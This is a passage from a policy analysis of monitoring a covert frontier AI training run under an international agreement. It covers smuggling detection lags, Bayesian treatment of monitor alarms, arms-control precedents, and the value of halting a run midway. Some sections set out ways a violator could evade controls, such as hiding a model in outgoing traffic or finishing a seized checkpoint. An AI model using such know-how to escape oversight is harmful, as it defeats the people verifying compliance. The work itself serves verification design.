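| Event | When it happened | When it became public | Lag |
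|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale H100 smuggling | Under way by early 2024 | Mid-2024 | About 6 months |
| Supermicro servers worth $510 million reach China, according to prosecutors | April–May 2025 | By April 2026 | Up to a year |
| Megaspeed imports Nvidia hardware | From 2023 | Smuggling suspicions reported in October 2025 | Up to 2 years or more |
| Chinese universities buy 56 restricted chips | July 2025–January 2026 | September 2026 | 8–14 months |
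| 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia | 2023–25 | September 2026 | 8 months to over 3 years |

The first row comes from policy analyst Gregory Allen's written testimony to the House science committee. Industry sources told him that large operations were running by early 2024. A few months later, reporters at The Information found participants in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The last two rows come from C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks. It used Chinese government records, trade data and company records, which exist only after a purchase or shipment.

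The Megaspeed case is especially relevant because of its size. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that the company bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia products. According to reporting quoted by Epoch AI, it imported at least 136,000 chips, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. The difference of 50,000 chips matches the number in the reference run. Most were newer models, so together they would be equivalent to about 111,000 H100s and could complete that run in 26 days. Nobody has proved that these chips went to China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that the US government put Megaspeed on its export blacklist on 23 November 2026, over a year after the first press reports of suspected smuggling.

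Publication dates overstate how long governments took to learn of these cases. The Commerce Department had stopped Supermicro shipments to the buyer long before the indictment became public, and intelligence services may have known earlier. Some agencies may learn of such cases within weeks, but no public evidence shows how often.

Trade statistics can reveal a broad pattern without identifying any one shipment. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, found that China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records the first country it goes to, and the category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But goods arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia are priced at roughly $350,000 to $450,000 per unit, which suggests that many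 contain AI chips. The analysts, whose firm sells supply chain data, estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. Even if that figure is right, it does not show which buildings hold the chips.

It is hard to say whether a state's covert project would be easier or harder to detect than this trade. Smugglers need customers, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so reporters could call the sellers. A government could move chips it already owned and put everyone involved under military secrecy. It might also avoid smuggling by renting chips abroad through front companies.

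On the other hand, intelligence services would presumably work harder to find a treaty violation. In June 2025, the Washington think tank CNAS (2025) was still recommending that US intelligence make export enforcement a top priority and that Congress set up a whistleblower programme. Both could raise the hazard rate, but probably not twentyfold.

### Plan A's hidden project

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, depends on making covert projects small and slow. According to Astral Codex Ten, China could hide at most the 1.5% of existing chips that the parties would fail to trace.

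The project's supplement on covert AI estimates this hidden share for a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. A commenter quotes the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post. Such an effort could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This is an 80% interval, which implies a one in ten chance that the share would be higher. At the time of the discussion, the median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The scenario assumes a world total of about 200 million at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million.

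These figures measure how much a violator could divert before the evidence became unambiguous, not the chance that monitors would detect the project in a given month or year. In the discussion, a defender of the post stresses that the 1.5 million is "before accounting for detection".

In the branch of the scenario that follows a covert project, the violator has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25% of the world total. Based on the power figures for Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, its computing equipment would draw between 425 and 700 MW. The authors think monitors would very likely detect a project of that size even if they missed the original diversion. The authors are more confident that lie detectors and better verification will rule out such a project by 2040.

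A cluster of 500,000 H100-equivalents could complete the reference run in under six days. With a 20% yearly chance of detection, intelligence agencies would catch such a run while it was under way about once in 300 attempts. Monitors would therefore need to detect the chips during the year of diversion, or while they sat in a hidden building before the run.

Plan A can tolerate this because it is meant to prevent a covert effort that would last much longer than a single run. Astral Codex Ten reports the project's estimate that a hidden effort would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and gain a decisive advantage. If the chance of detection is 20% a year, the chance over ten years is 89%. Even at 5% a year, it is 40%. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the same reasoning, saying that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large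 data centers that governments could declare, and that a project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the open ones.

The decade is therefore a crucial assumption, and critics have attacked it. The commenter who quoted the supplement asks what would stop a secret project from reinventing algorithms banned under the deal, and argues from estimates of the human brain's computing needs that 1.5 million H100-equivalents might be ample for superintelligence. A reply under *Additional research for Plan A* accepts that algorithms would spread to covert projects. This is why the plan would hold back algorithms and let progress come mainly from more chips, which a hidden project cannot easily obtain. The post says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and still have "substantial uncertainty".

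*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by the research group Forethought, warns that detection taking several days could be too slow. Under Plan A, the world's stock of chips would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, so an explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033. Forethought's main concern is a country that uses its declared chips to break the deal, and Plan A would monitor those chips directly. But if that monitoring failed and only intelligence gathering remained, a 20% yearly chance of detection would amount to less than 1% over those two weeks.

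## From an ambiguous anomaly to a compliance finding

Sensors, inspectors and informants can show that something is wrong at a site, but a state or an agency still has to decide that a party has broken the agreement. In four well-documented arms control cases, that decision came between six months and six years after the first observation, while the reference run lasts only 58 days.

### Six steps after the first signal

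Suppose power sensors at a declared site raise an alarm. Analysts first rule out faulty equipment and known causes such as maintenance. Next, they look for a second source of evidence, ask the host government for an explanation and send inspectors to the site. Specialists then judge all the evidence together, and political leaders decide whether to declare a breach.

| Step | Quick | Slow | Usual cause of delay |
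|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 1 day | 1 week | A backlog of false alarms |
| Second source | 2 days | 3 weeks | Cloud over the site, or an agency that won't share its data |
| Explanation | 3 days | 1 month | Partial answers and counter-questions |
| Access to the site | 2 days | 2 months | Disputes over what inspectors may see |
| Technical judgement | 4 days | 1 month | Evidence that also fits permitted work |
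| Political decision | 2 days | Years | Secret sources, diplomacy and other negotiations |

These durations are illustrative. The quick ones assume that the parties agreed on the procedure beforehand and that the host cooperates. They add up to 14 days, or 24% of the reference run. The slow ones add up to almost five months before the political decision begins.

Some of the steps can overlap. If monitors looked for a second source, asked for an explanation and requested access on the same day, the quick total would fall to 10 days. But a request gives the operator time to alter records, so at a declared site it seems wise to secure copies of the logs first. At an undeclared site, where the hardware is hard to move, monitors lose little by asking at once.

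Technical judgement and political decision are separate steps because different people make them. Coats explains in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation* that American intelligence agencies analyse suspicious activity, while policy officials decide whether it breaks a treaty.

### Why one alarm rarely settles the matter

Suppose there are 1,000 declared sites and one of them hosts a covert run. A monitor catches 95% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 1%. It will probably flag the guilty site, but it will also flag about 10 of the 999 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged site is guilty is therefore only

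0.95 / (0.95 + 9.99) = 8.7%

Bayes' rule gives the same answer in a form that makes it easy to add evidence:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the signal if guilty / chance of the signal if innocent)

For this monitor the ratio in brackets is 95. The odds of guilt start at 1 to 999 and rise to 95 to 999 after one alarm. A second alarm, from an independent monitor with the same error rates, would multiply the odds by 95 again, bringing them to 9,025 to 999, a probability of 90%. A third such alarm would raise the probability to 99.9%.

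The probability assigned to a covert run before an alarm matters as much as the monitor's accuracy. If intelligence had already suggested a 10% chance of a covert run at the site, one alarm would raise it to 91%. Two governments can therefore agree on every reading and still disagree about whether a covert run took place, because one of them trusted the suspect more beforehand.

A suspected host's reaction is also evidence, but only to the extent that guilty and innocent hosts would react differently. Both would deny the charge, so a denial barely changes the probability of guilt. A refusal to admit inspectors is more informative. If 80% of guilty hosts would refuse, and 20% of innocent ones would too because they have other secrets to protect, a refusal is four times as likely when the host is guilty. It would then raise the probability of guilt from 9% to 28% after one alarm, and from 90%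 to 97% after two.

A visit that finds nothing is weak evidence of innocence if the operator could have paused the run. If inspectors recognise half of all covert runs, a clean visit after two alarms lowers the probability of a covert run only from 90% to 82%.

### When two signals have the same cause

The 90% figure depends on the two monitors giving false alarms for unrelated reasons. A fault in the electricity grid could distort a site's power readings and also stop its chips from reporting, causing both monitors to raise an alarm about a compliant site. The table shows how quickly such shared causes weaken the second signal.

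| Share of the first monitor's false alarms whose cause also sets off the second | Probability of guilt after both alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 1% | 82% |
| 10% | 45% |
| 50% | 15% |

If every false alarm had a cause that triggered both monitors, the second monitor would add nothing and the probability would stay at about 9%. Two meters on the same power cable are close to this case. Purchase records would add more to a power meter than a second meter would, since a grid fault can't create a purchase record.

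Analysts may not know whether their sources are independent. Intelligence services protect their informants' identities even from allies, so two governments may each contribute a report without realising that both came from the same person.

### How long four findings took

| Case | First observation | Formal finding | Admission or confirmation | Main causes of delay before the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
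| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | January 1984, firmer in February 1985 | Soviet admission, October 1989 | Some technical doubt, then diplomacy |
| 9M729 missile | 2008 | July 2014 | No admission; reported long-range use in October 2025 | Technical doubt, then politics |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak | Autumn 1979 | January 1984, on the wider weapons programme | Russian admission, 1992 | Technical doubt and lack of access |
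| Al Kibar reactor | April 2008, when the IAEA received the evidence | May 2011 | No admission by the Assad government | Late sharing of secret evidence, then refused access |

The Krasnoyarsk finding was the quickest. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed the two superpowers to build large early-warning radars only along their borders, facing outward. An American satellite found one deep inside Siberia. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that construction had begun several years earlier, and attributes the late discovery to cloud and the long Arctic night. The news was public within weeks, and by 5 August the Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) was criticising the Reagan administration for its silence.

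The radar was easy to see, but its purpose was disputed. The treaty allowed large radars anywhere if they tracked objects in space, and Moscow said that this one did. American analysts had to infer its function from its location, direction and capability. In a January 1984 message to Congress, President Reagan concluded that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984). A year later, the administration dropped the qualification (Reagan Library, 1985).

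It took almost five more years to get an admission, mostly for political reasons. The Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty in a December 1986 note that George Washington University has put online. But an ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* described the dispute as a matter of "face". In 1988 Moscow offered to dismantle the radar while still denying the violation, according to the same paper's *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. Its *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports that Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze then told the Soviet parliament that the radar was an open violation, and said the leadership had needed four years to sort the matter out. Washington made its finding without waiting for the admission, and a finding on a covert training run shouldn't depend on one either.

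#### A missile tested in two halves

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, but let each side test missiles meant for ships or aircraft from a fixed launcher on land. According to Coats, Russia used this exception to hide a violation by flying the 9M729 far beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Either kind of test could pass as legal, and the violation became clear only when analysts established that both involved the same missile.

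The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives dates that divide the six years into stages. About three years passed between the first tests in 2008 and late 2011, by which time the Obama administration had concluded that the tests were a violation and told Congress of its concerns. Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, later testified that the United States hadn't known until late in the test series that the missile was ground-launched. American officials raised the violation with Russia a year and a half later, in May 2013, and published a finding 14 months after that. Nearly half of the delay came after the administration had reached its own conclusion.

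Two senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet to protect the ratification of New START. The Senate approved that treaty in December 2010, so the vote can't explain the later delay. The Congressional Research Service suggests that officials may have wanted more data and more time to analyse it.

Secrecy then prolonged the dispute. The United States privately gave Russia details such as test coordinates but did not publish the missile's name until late 2017. Coats says that Russia kept denying the charge and asking for more information to learn how the Americans had detected the tests. Once the name was public, Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said its range was legal. In October 2025, 17 years after the first tests and six after the treaty ended, a 9M729 flew more than 1,200 km to its target in Ukraine, according to a military source cited in The Star's *Russia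 uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025) reports that analysts reviewed images of debris that carried the missile's designation.

#### An outbreak and a bombed building

News of the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk reached the West about six months after the outbreak. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* describes Western analysts as stunned, since they had missed every clue that the Soviet Union was producing material for biological weapons. According to the National Security Archive, they went back to satellite images and intercepts from the spring of the outbreak and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, and a visit to the city by the defence minister. The roadblocks alone would have been weak evidence because they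 also fitted the Soviet story about contaminated meat, but the trucks and the minister's visit were harder to reconcile with it.

American agencies still disagreed about what the accident proved. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Assessment*, from the papers of a March 1980 meeting, most members of an intelligence committee saw a high probability of an active weapons programme at the site. The State Department agreed that the accident pointed to biological weapons stocks but found the evidence of current production inadequate. The formal finding of January 1984 covered the whole Soviet programme. Its accusation about that programme was correct, but it also accused Moscow of involvement in toxin attacks in Southeast Asia. Many scientists came to doubt that second charge after samples of the supposed toxin, "yellow rain", proved to contain bee droppings.

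President Yeltsin made the 1992 admission, according to the blog article *Anthrax in USSR* (2011), and Russia let Western scientists investigate at about the same time. Without needing secret sources, they showed in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone stretching south from the military facility, that livestock had died further along the same line, and that the line matched the wind direction shortly before the outbreak. Investigators with access in 1979 could probably have done this work within months.

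The IAEA lost time over Al Kibar because other governments controlled the evidence and the site. The United States briefed the agency only in April 2008, seven months after Israel bombed the building, and by then Syria had cleared the ruins and built over them. Inspectors visited once, that June, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria attributed these to Israeli munitions and refused further visits. The agency concluded in May 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, and its board declared Syria in breach the following month.

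### Daley's argument that better monitoring can backfire

More data would have helped in each of these cases, but a state has to give some of that data up. In August 2026 Daley argued that the problems of AI verification feed on one another, so that solving one can aggravate the next:

1. Data that proves compliance also reveals secrets, so the monitored state restricts what it provides.
2. With less data, monitors are less certain.
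3. Domestic opponents of the agreement use the uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof.
4. A higher standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which makes the monitored state more afraid of espionage.

Better analysis can speed up the investigation of an anomaly. But software that recognises a forbidden run might also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, based on routine chip reports, or how reliable a country's computing is, based on outages. A state must also consider what a rival could learn by using future systems to analyse data stored today.

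In the earlier example, two independent alarms gave a 90% probability of guilt. If a restriction on data raised each monitor's false alarm rate from 1% to 5%, that probability would fall to 27%. A third alarm would bring it back to about 90%, but a third sensor is another source of leaks.

The historical record supports parts of the argument. The United States withheld evidence about the 9M729 while Russia tried to find out how it had been caught. Daley's own example of raising the standard comes from the test ban debates. A state can muffle an underground nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, but opponents of a ban assumed that this would be easy and treated any remaining chance of evasion as sufficient reason to reject the ban.

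Krasnoyarsk fits Daley's cycle less well because the satellite needed no Soviet cooperation, so better images gave Moscow no new reason to restrict access. Daley cites a comparison by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe that helps explain the difference, between missile silos, which are easy to recognise from outside, and fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A hidden building with 50,000 chips is like a silo, while a declared data center that serves customers and trains models is like a fermenter. Daley's cycle is therefore likely to be strongest at declared sites.

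The cycle also weakens if monitors can learn whether a site complies without learning much else. Daley calls this "filterability" and wants the inspected party to be able to check what monitors collected, kept and disclosed. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six narrow verification tasks, but Daley considers it unproven that a whole monitoring regime could limit them against a state. The argument makes it plausible that better monitoring could do more harm than good, but includes no estimate of how often it would.

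### Panda's argument against worst-case thinking

Demands for ever-higher verification standards often start from worst-case scenarios. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) argue that good verification means avoiding worst-case thinking. Governments find this hard when a technology could have grave consequences. Fear of a Soviet first strike, for example, never entirely left American planning, and Panda and McKeon see similar fears about rogue superintelligence and about rivals crossing key thresholds first. They also think politics has obstructed nuclear verification more than technology has.

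A simple decision rule shows what worst-case thinking does to a finding. A government that wants to minimise its expected losses should declare a breach when the probability of guilt exceeds

cost of a false accusation / (cost of a false accusation + cost of a missed violation)

If a missed violation and a false accusation are equally bad, the threshold for accusing a site is 50%, and the 8.7% probability of a violation after a single alarm falls far short. If a missed violation is ten times as bad as a false accusation, the threshold is 9.1%. One alarm is then nearly enough, although more than nine in ten accusations made on that basis would be false. If a missed violation is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is just under 0.1%, and the government should accuse all 1,000 sites before any monitor has raised an alarm. Evidence no longer matters at that point, which is a good reason to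 accept Panda's warning.

A monitor's average performance can be misleading because a violator looks for the weakest point in a regime. Russia, for example, chose a test programme that exploited the INF Treaty's exception for fixed launchers. Designers have to consider capable cheats, but they should also consider how much cheating would hinder the violator. The most effective disguise in Kimpson and colleagues' power simulations would have nearly doubled the length of the reference run. Daley suggests testing evasion methods against threat models agreed beforehand, with independent replication and stated margins of error. This would let negotiators take a bad case seriously without having to rule out every imaginable trick.

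The decision rule also allows different thresholds at different steps. An unnecessary inspection does much less harm than a false public accusation, so a worried government can reasonably ask for access at 9% but wait for stronger evidence before declaring a breach.

### Rules that would shorten the process

The parties could fix such thresholds in the agreement, so that they don't have to negotiate them after an alarm. A threshold needs concrete claims that someone can check, and Shih and colleagues discuss how to turn broad governance goals into such claims. The table assumes that independent monitors, each with the error rates used above, check 1,000 sites once a month.

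| Alarms required | Innocent sites flagged | Chance of flagging a covert run at each check |
|---|---|---|
| One | 120 a year | 95% |
| Two | About one a year | 90% |
| Three | One in about 80 years | 86% |

One alarm might require the operator to hand over records, two might allow an inspection, and three might be enough for a finding. False alarms would lead to about ten requests a month to innocent operators and roughly one needless inspection a year, or more if the monitors' errors have common causes. With fixed thresholds, a violator would also know exactly how much it can risk.

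Deadlines for answers would limit stalling, but only if they required specific records within, say, three days, because a government can issue a denial immediately and repeat it for years, as Russia did. A rushed but honest operator will sometimes send incomplete or mistaken records, which may look like deceit. Deadlines can also apply to the accuser. Reagan's 1984 findings came in a report that Congress required by law, and they graded the charges from violations through "almost certainly" and "probably" to "likely". Waiting for certainty about Krasnoyarsk would have taken the administration another year. But a deadline can also force an accusation before there is enough evidence, and a finding made at 90% confidence will be wrong about one time in ten.

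Automatic access after an alarm would remove the vote that the MIRI draft requires before a challenge inspection. This could save weeks, and would have mattered even more at Al Kibar, where Syria could refuse to let inspectors return. It would also expose the most secrets. A rival might trigger alarms at a site it wanted to see, for example by interfering with a network link so that the chips stopped reporting. The parties could limit this risk by requiring two alarms from different kinds of monitor and by restricting what inspectors may examine.

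A standing technical body could begin work on the day of an alarm because its staff, security clearances and methods would already be in place. Past treaties show that regular meetings are not enough. The Soviet Union and the United States discussed the Krasnoyarsk radar in a joint commission without settling the dispute, and Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, complained that the commission was a technical forum for ambiguities when the problem was violations. The INF Treaty's commission, which also consisted of the disputing governments, met over the 9M729 missile in 2016 and 2017 and made no progress.

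Daley proposes a cleared or jointly trusted panel for the most sensitive technical tests. The panel would protect its methods but release its conclusions and their uncertainty. A similar panel could assess alarms. It would hold secrets from both sides, so a single spy on it could do great damage. An innocent state would also find it harder to clear its name after a mistaken judgement by the panel than after a rival's accusation. The parties would need to set the panel up early. An international group of scientists spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's verification system, and Daley wants much shorter cycles for AI.

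The remaining choice is to collect evidence that monitors can show to others. Governments with secret sources can sometimes use them to decide where to point a commercial satellite, then publish the image instead of the tip. This protects the source but adds a delay until the satellite gets a clear view. Jointly owned sensors at declared sites would avoid that delay, because both parties would receive the same signed readings at the same time. But a violator could also use those readings to learn how well its disguise was working.

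## What a finding is worth midway through a run and after it

When monitors stop a run, the violator keeps the latest checkpoint. By day 6, 10% of the way through the reference run, training has used 10^25 FLOP. This is ten times the MIRI draft's ceiling and more than twice the roughly 4 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025. By day 29 the total is 5 × 10^25. The benefit of stopping the run depends on how much the remaining computation would have improved the model.

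### How much the rest of the run would add

Developers track a language model's progress by its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token of text. Some loss would remain however long they trained, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest is removable, and it falls as a power of the computation used:

removable loss ∝ (total FLOP)^(−γ)

Relationships like this are called scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published an influential one in 2022, based on more than 400 training runs. It estimates loss from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

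loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part that training can't remove. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the exponent on computation as γ = αβ/(α + β) for a developer who picks the best model size for each budget.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (*Chinchilla Scaling*, 2024) refitted the law to data they reconstructed from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the original estimates fit those data poorly. Hoffmann's team later confirmed that its fitting procedure had stopped too early. The refitted values of α = 0.348 and β = 0.366 give γ = 0.178. A run with a tenth of the computation leaves 10^0.178 = 1.51 times as much removable loss as the full run, and a run with half leaves 1.13 times as much.

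Those figures are for models planned for the smaller budget. A checkpoint from a larger run does slightly worse because it is too large for the data it has seen. On the 2024 fit, the best model for 10^26 FLOP has about 1 trillion parameters and trains on 16 trillion tokens. After a tenth of the run, it has used 10^25 FLOP and seen 1.6 trillion tokens. The best model for 10^25 FLOP has 310 billion parameters and trains on 5.3 trillion tokens. The last column of the table gives the size of a planned run that would produce a model as good as the checkpoint.

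| Share of the run | Day | Extra removable loss, planned model | Extra removable loss, checkpoint | Equivalent planned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 | 51% | 64% | 6% |
| 25% | 14 | 28% | 32% | 21% |
| 50% | 29 | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| 100% | 58 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most of the improvement after day 6 comes before day 29, so a slow decision can come too late to prevent it. If inspectors saw the run on day 6 and needed the 25 days of processing from the earlier example, the finding would come on day 31.

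A violator who expected to be caught could train a smaller model. A model with 310 billion parameters would be the best possible for the computation used by day 6, but if the run finished, its removable loss would be 9% higher than the larger model's, which is equivalent to wasting 38% of the computation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers sometimes accept such inefficiency anyway because small models are cheaper to run.

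#### Newer estimates

In *Skaling*, Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026) argue that the 2022 formula wrongly treats model size and data as independent. They raise the sum of the two terms to a power k, which cuts the formula's average prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 3 and multiplies γ by k. They fitted the new formula to their own training runs at Meta and to Farseer, an outside set of 404 runs. The table applies each fit to the reference run, assuming the best model size for each budget.

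| Fit | γ | Extra removable loss at 10% | Extra removable loss at 50% | Extra total loss at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 original | 0.155 | 43% | 11% | 2% |
| 2024 refit | 0.178 | 51% | 13% | 2% |
| 2026, Meta's runs | 0.105 | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| 2026, Farseer runs | 0.072 | 18% | 5% | 17% |

The newer fits treat more of the loss as removable, so they show a larger gap in total loss even though the percentages of removable loss are smaller. An early halt therefore seems less valuable only when measured by those percentages. Videau and colleagues caution that none of their runs was large enough to show where the loss levels off, so the data can't determine how much of it is removable. The distinction between removable and total loss also explains much of the disagreement over published exponents. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) puts the exponent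 at about 0.15 for removable loss and about 0.05 for total loss.

All of these numbers involve a long extrapolation. Hoffmann's largest models had a little over 16 billion parameters, and Meta's largest run used about 10^22 FLOP, a ten-thousandth of what the reference run uses. Scaling laws sometimes extrapolate well. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), a fitted law correctly predicted the loss of a run with eight times the computation of any run in the fit. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* cites a survey that found laws built from small models unreliable.

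Closing a gap of a few percent in loss can take a lot of computation. In the experiments of *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), a loss 2–4% higher was equivalent to wasting 19–33% of the computation.

Time may be a more useful measure of the setback. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a violator stopped halfway would have to wait about eight months before the amount of computation it had already used would be enough to train the full model. One stopped at 10% would wait about two years. At the slower rate Rahman assumed for the MIRI draft, 1.5 times a year, the waits would be about 20 months and nearly six years. Stopping a run therefore achieves much more if the agreement also slows research.

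### Why a checkpoint needs finishing

The table of checkpoints is based on the assumption that the violator had finished the model properly. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters. A high rate speeds up progress but keeps the parameters jumping around a good solution, so developers lower it towards the end of training to let them settle. Under the common cosine schedule, the rate falls gradually towards an end date chosen in advance. *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) points out that a checkpoint from halfway through has been trained at rates chosen for a decay that has not finished. It is therefore worse than a model whose developer planned to end training at that point.

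A violator can recover most of this loss quickly. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) tested a schedule that holds the learning rate constant, then lowers it to zero in a short final cooldown. When the cooldown took 10–20% of all steps, the result matched or beat a cosine schedule of the same length. In a run of 200,000 steps, a cooldown of 10,000 steps nearly matched the cosine schedule.

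This is now an ordinary way to train. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese project that kept its main run at a constant learning rate. Whenever the project needed a finished model, it copied the run and lowered the rate only on the copy, so the main run could continue unchanged. For one model, the first such branch took 100,000 steps, compared with 3 million for that phase of training.

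On the full cluster, a 5% cooldown would take a violator about a day and a half at day 29 and seven hours at day 6. If the other parties announced a finding two days before they cut the power, the violator could finish its model in that time, and it could also take the checkpoint elsewhere. A hidden cluster of 5,000 H100-equivalents would need about two weeks to do the day-29 cooldown. Even without more training, the violator could average several recent checkpoints. The 2024 experiments found that averaging considerably improved models trained at a constant learning rate, though not as much as a cooldown.

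A surviving checkpoint also gives the violator a head start on a second attempt, so monitors who stop the chips but leave the checkpoints only delay the project. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the reference run takes 289 days from the beginning but only 145 from the halfway point.

### Reinforcement learning follows a different curve

A finding midway through pre-training would normally come before the developer has done any large-scale reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied how success on mathematics problems grows with the computation C spent on this stage. They found an S-curve:

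share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C_mid is the amount of computation that gives half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The team fitted this curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and correctly predicted its results up to 100,000. In one comparison, their preferred method had a B of about 2. If a violator's run had the same B and was planned to use four times C_mid, it would achieve 15% of its planned gain after a tenth of the computation, 53% after a quarter and 85% after half. Halting the run at a tenth would prevent most of the gain from this stage, but halting it halfway would prevent little.

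*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is hard to predict what a longer run would add. Over the first 200 steps of training, the S-curve fitted the results about as well as a formula in which every doubling of computation brings the same improvement. When training continued to step 350, a model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to that formula, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off.

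The reinforcement learning that follows pre-training can be small enough to hide. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours to train R1-Zero with reinforcement learning, which was 3.75% of the computation used for its pre-training. A thousand GPUs could do that in just over four days. More recent models use far more computation for this stage, but a violator with a stolen or hidden checkpoint could still gain a lot from a modest cluster.

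The checkpoint also already has some of the finished model's ability. On a planning task called BoxNet, Cheng and colleagues' model solved 3.8% of problems on a single attempt before reinforcement learning and 9.9% after it. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, the original model solved 34%. A violator who had enough chips and could check answers automatically might get useful work from an unfinished model by running it many times.

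### Whether abilities arrive smoothly or late

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, but governments will mostly care about particular abilities, such as writing working cyberattacks. If a dangerous ability appeared only near the end of training, stopping the run at 50% would prevent it.

Some sudden jumps come from the way people measure ability. If a task requires 20 correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the task 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time, and at 98%, 67%. A test that counts only completed tasks would show a leap even though the underlying skill improves gradually.

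Other jumps seem to be real. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined small language models of five sizes, with ten training runs per size that differed only in random starting values. In one test, models had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. They learned to do this abruptly, at different points in training, and some of the smallest never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

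The researchers traced these jumps to attention patterns, which determine which earlier words a model uses to predict the next one. When they copied the new patterns into the last checkpoint before a jump, that checkpoint gained most of the ability. A checkpoint that fails a test may therefore be very close to passing it. The largest of these models had only 410 million parameters and the tasks were simple, so the results may not carry over to the abilities that worry governments.

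*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a more predictable pattern, in which performance on a hard task stays at chance until the pre-training loss falls below a threshold. On the 2024 fit, 78% of the fall in loss between day 6 and day 58 happens by day 29, the midpoint of the run. Halting then would prevent an ability only if its threshold lay in the remaining 22%. The review also describes a study in which every model with more than one layer changed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. The reference run would pass that point in its first half hour.

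Monitors can't tell from the overall loss curve which abilities a model has acquired. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) found that a model makes many sudden gains on particular kinds of data, which don't show up in the average because they happen at different times. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that real transitions and measurement effects can occur together. Inspectors who seize a checkpoint should therefore test its abilities directly instead of inferring them from how much of the run is complete. They should give it a cooldown first, since they might otherwise underestimate what the violator could make of it.

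### What completion changes

The violator can copy the model at any stage, but a copy made after day 58 is the finished model. The chips used to train it would fill 78 trucks, but a model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in about four and a half hours.

Limits on outgoing data are less useful at a large site than they might seem. If 6,250 servers each send 40 kilobytes of text a second, as in the earlier example, the site's normal traffic is 250 megabytes a second. A violator who disguised the model as 1% of that traffic could send it out in about nine days. The violator could also send out checkpoints during the run, or have someone carry a drive off the site.

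Once a copy of the model may have left the site, inspectors can't confirm that every copy is gone. They can count chips and watch them being removed, but deleting the model at one site doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. A government that finds a completed run should probably assume that the model survives.

### What a late finding can still achieve

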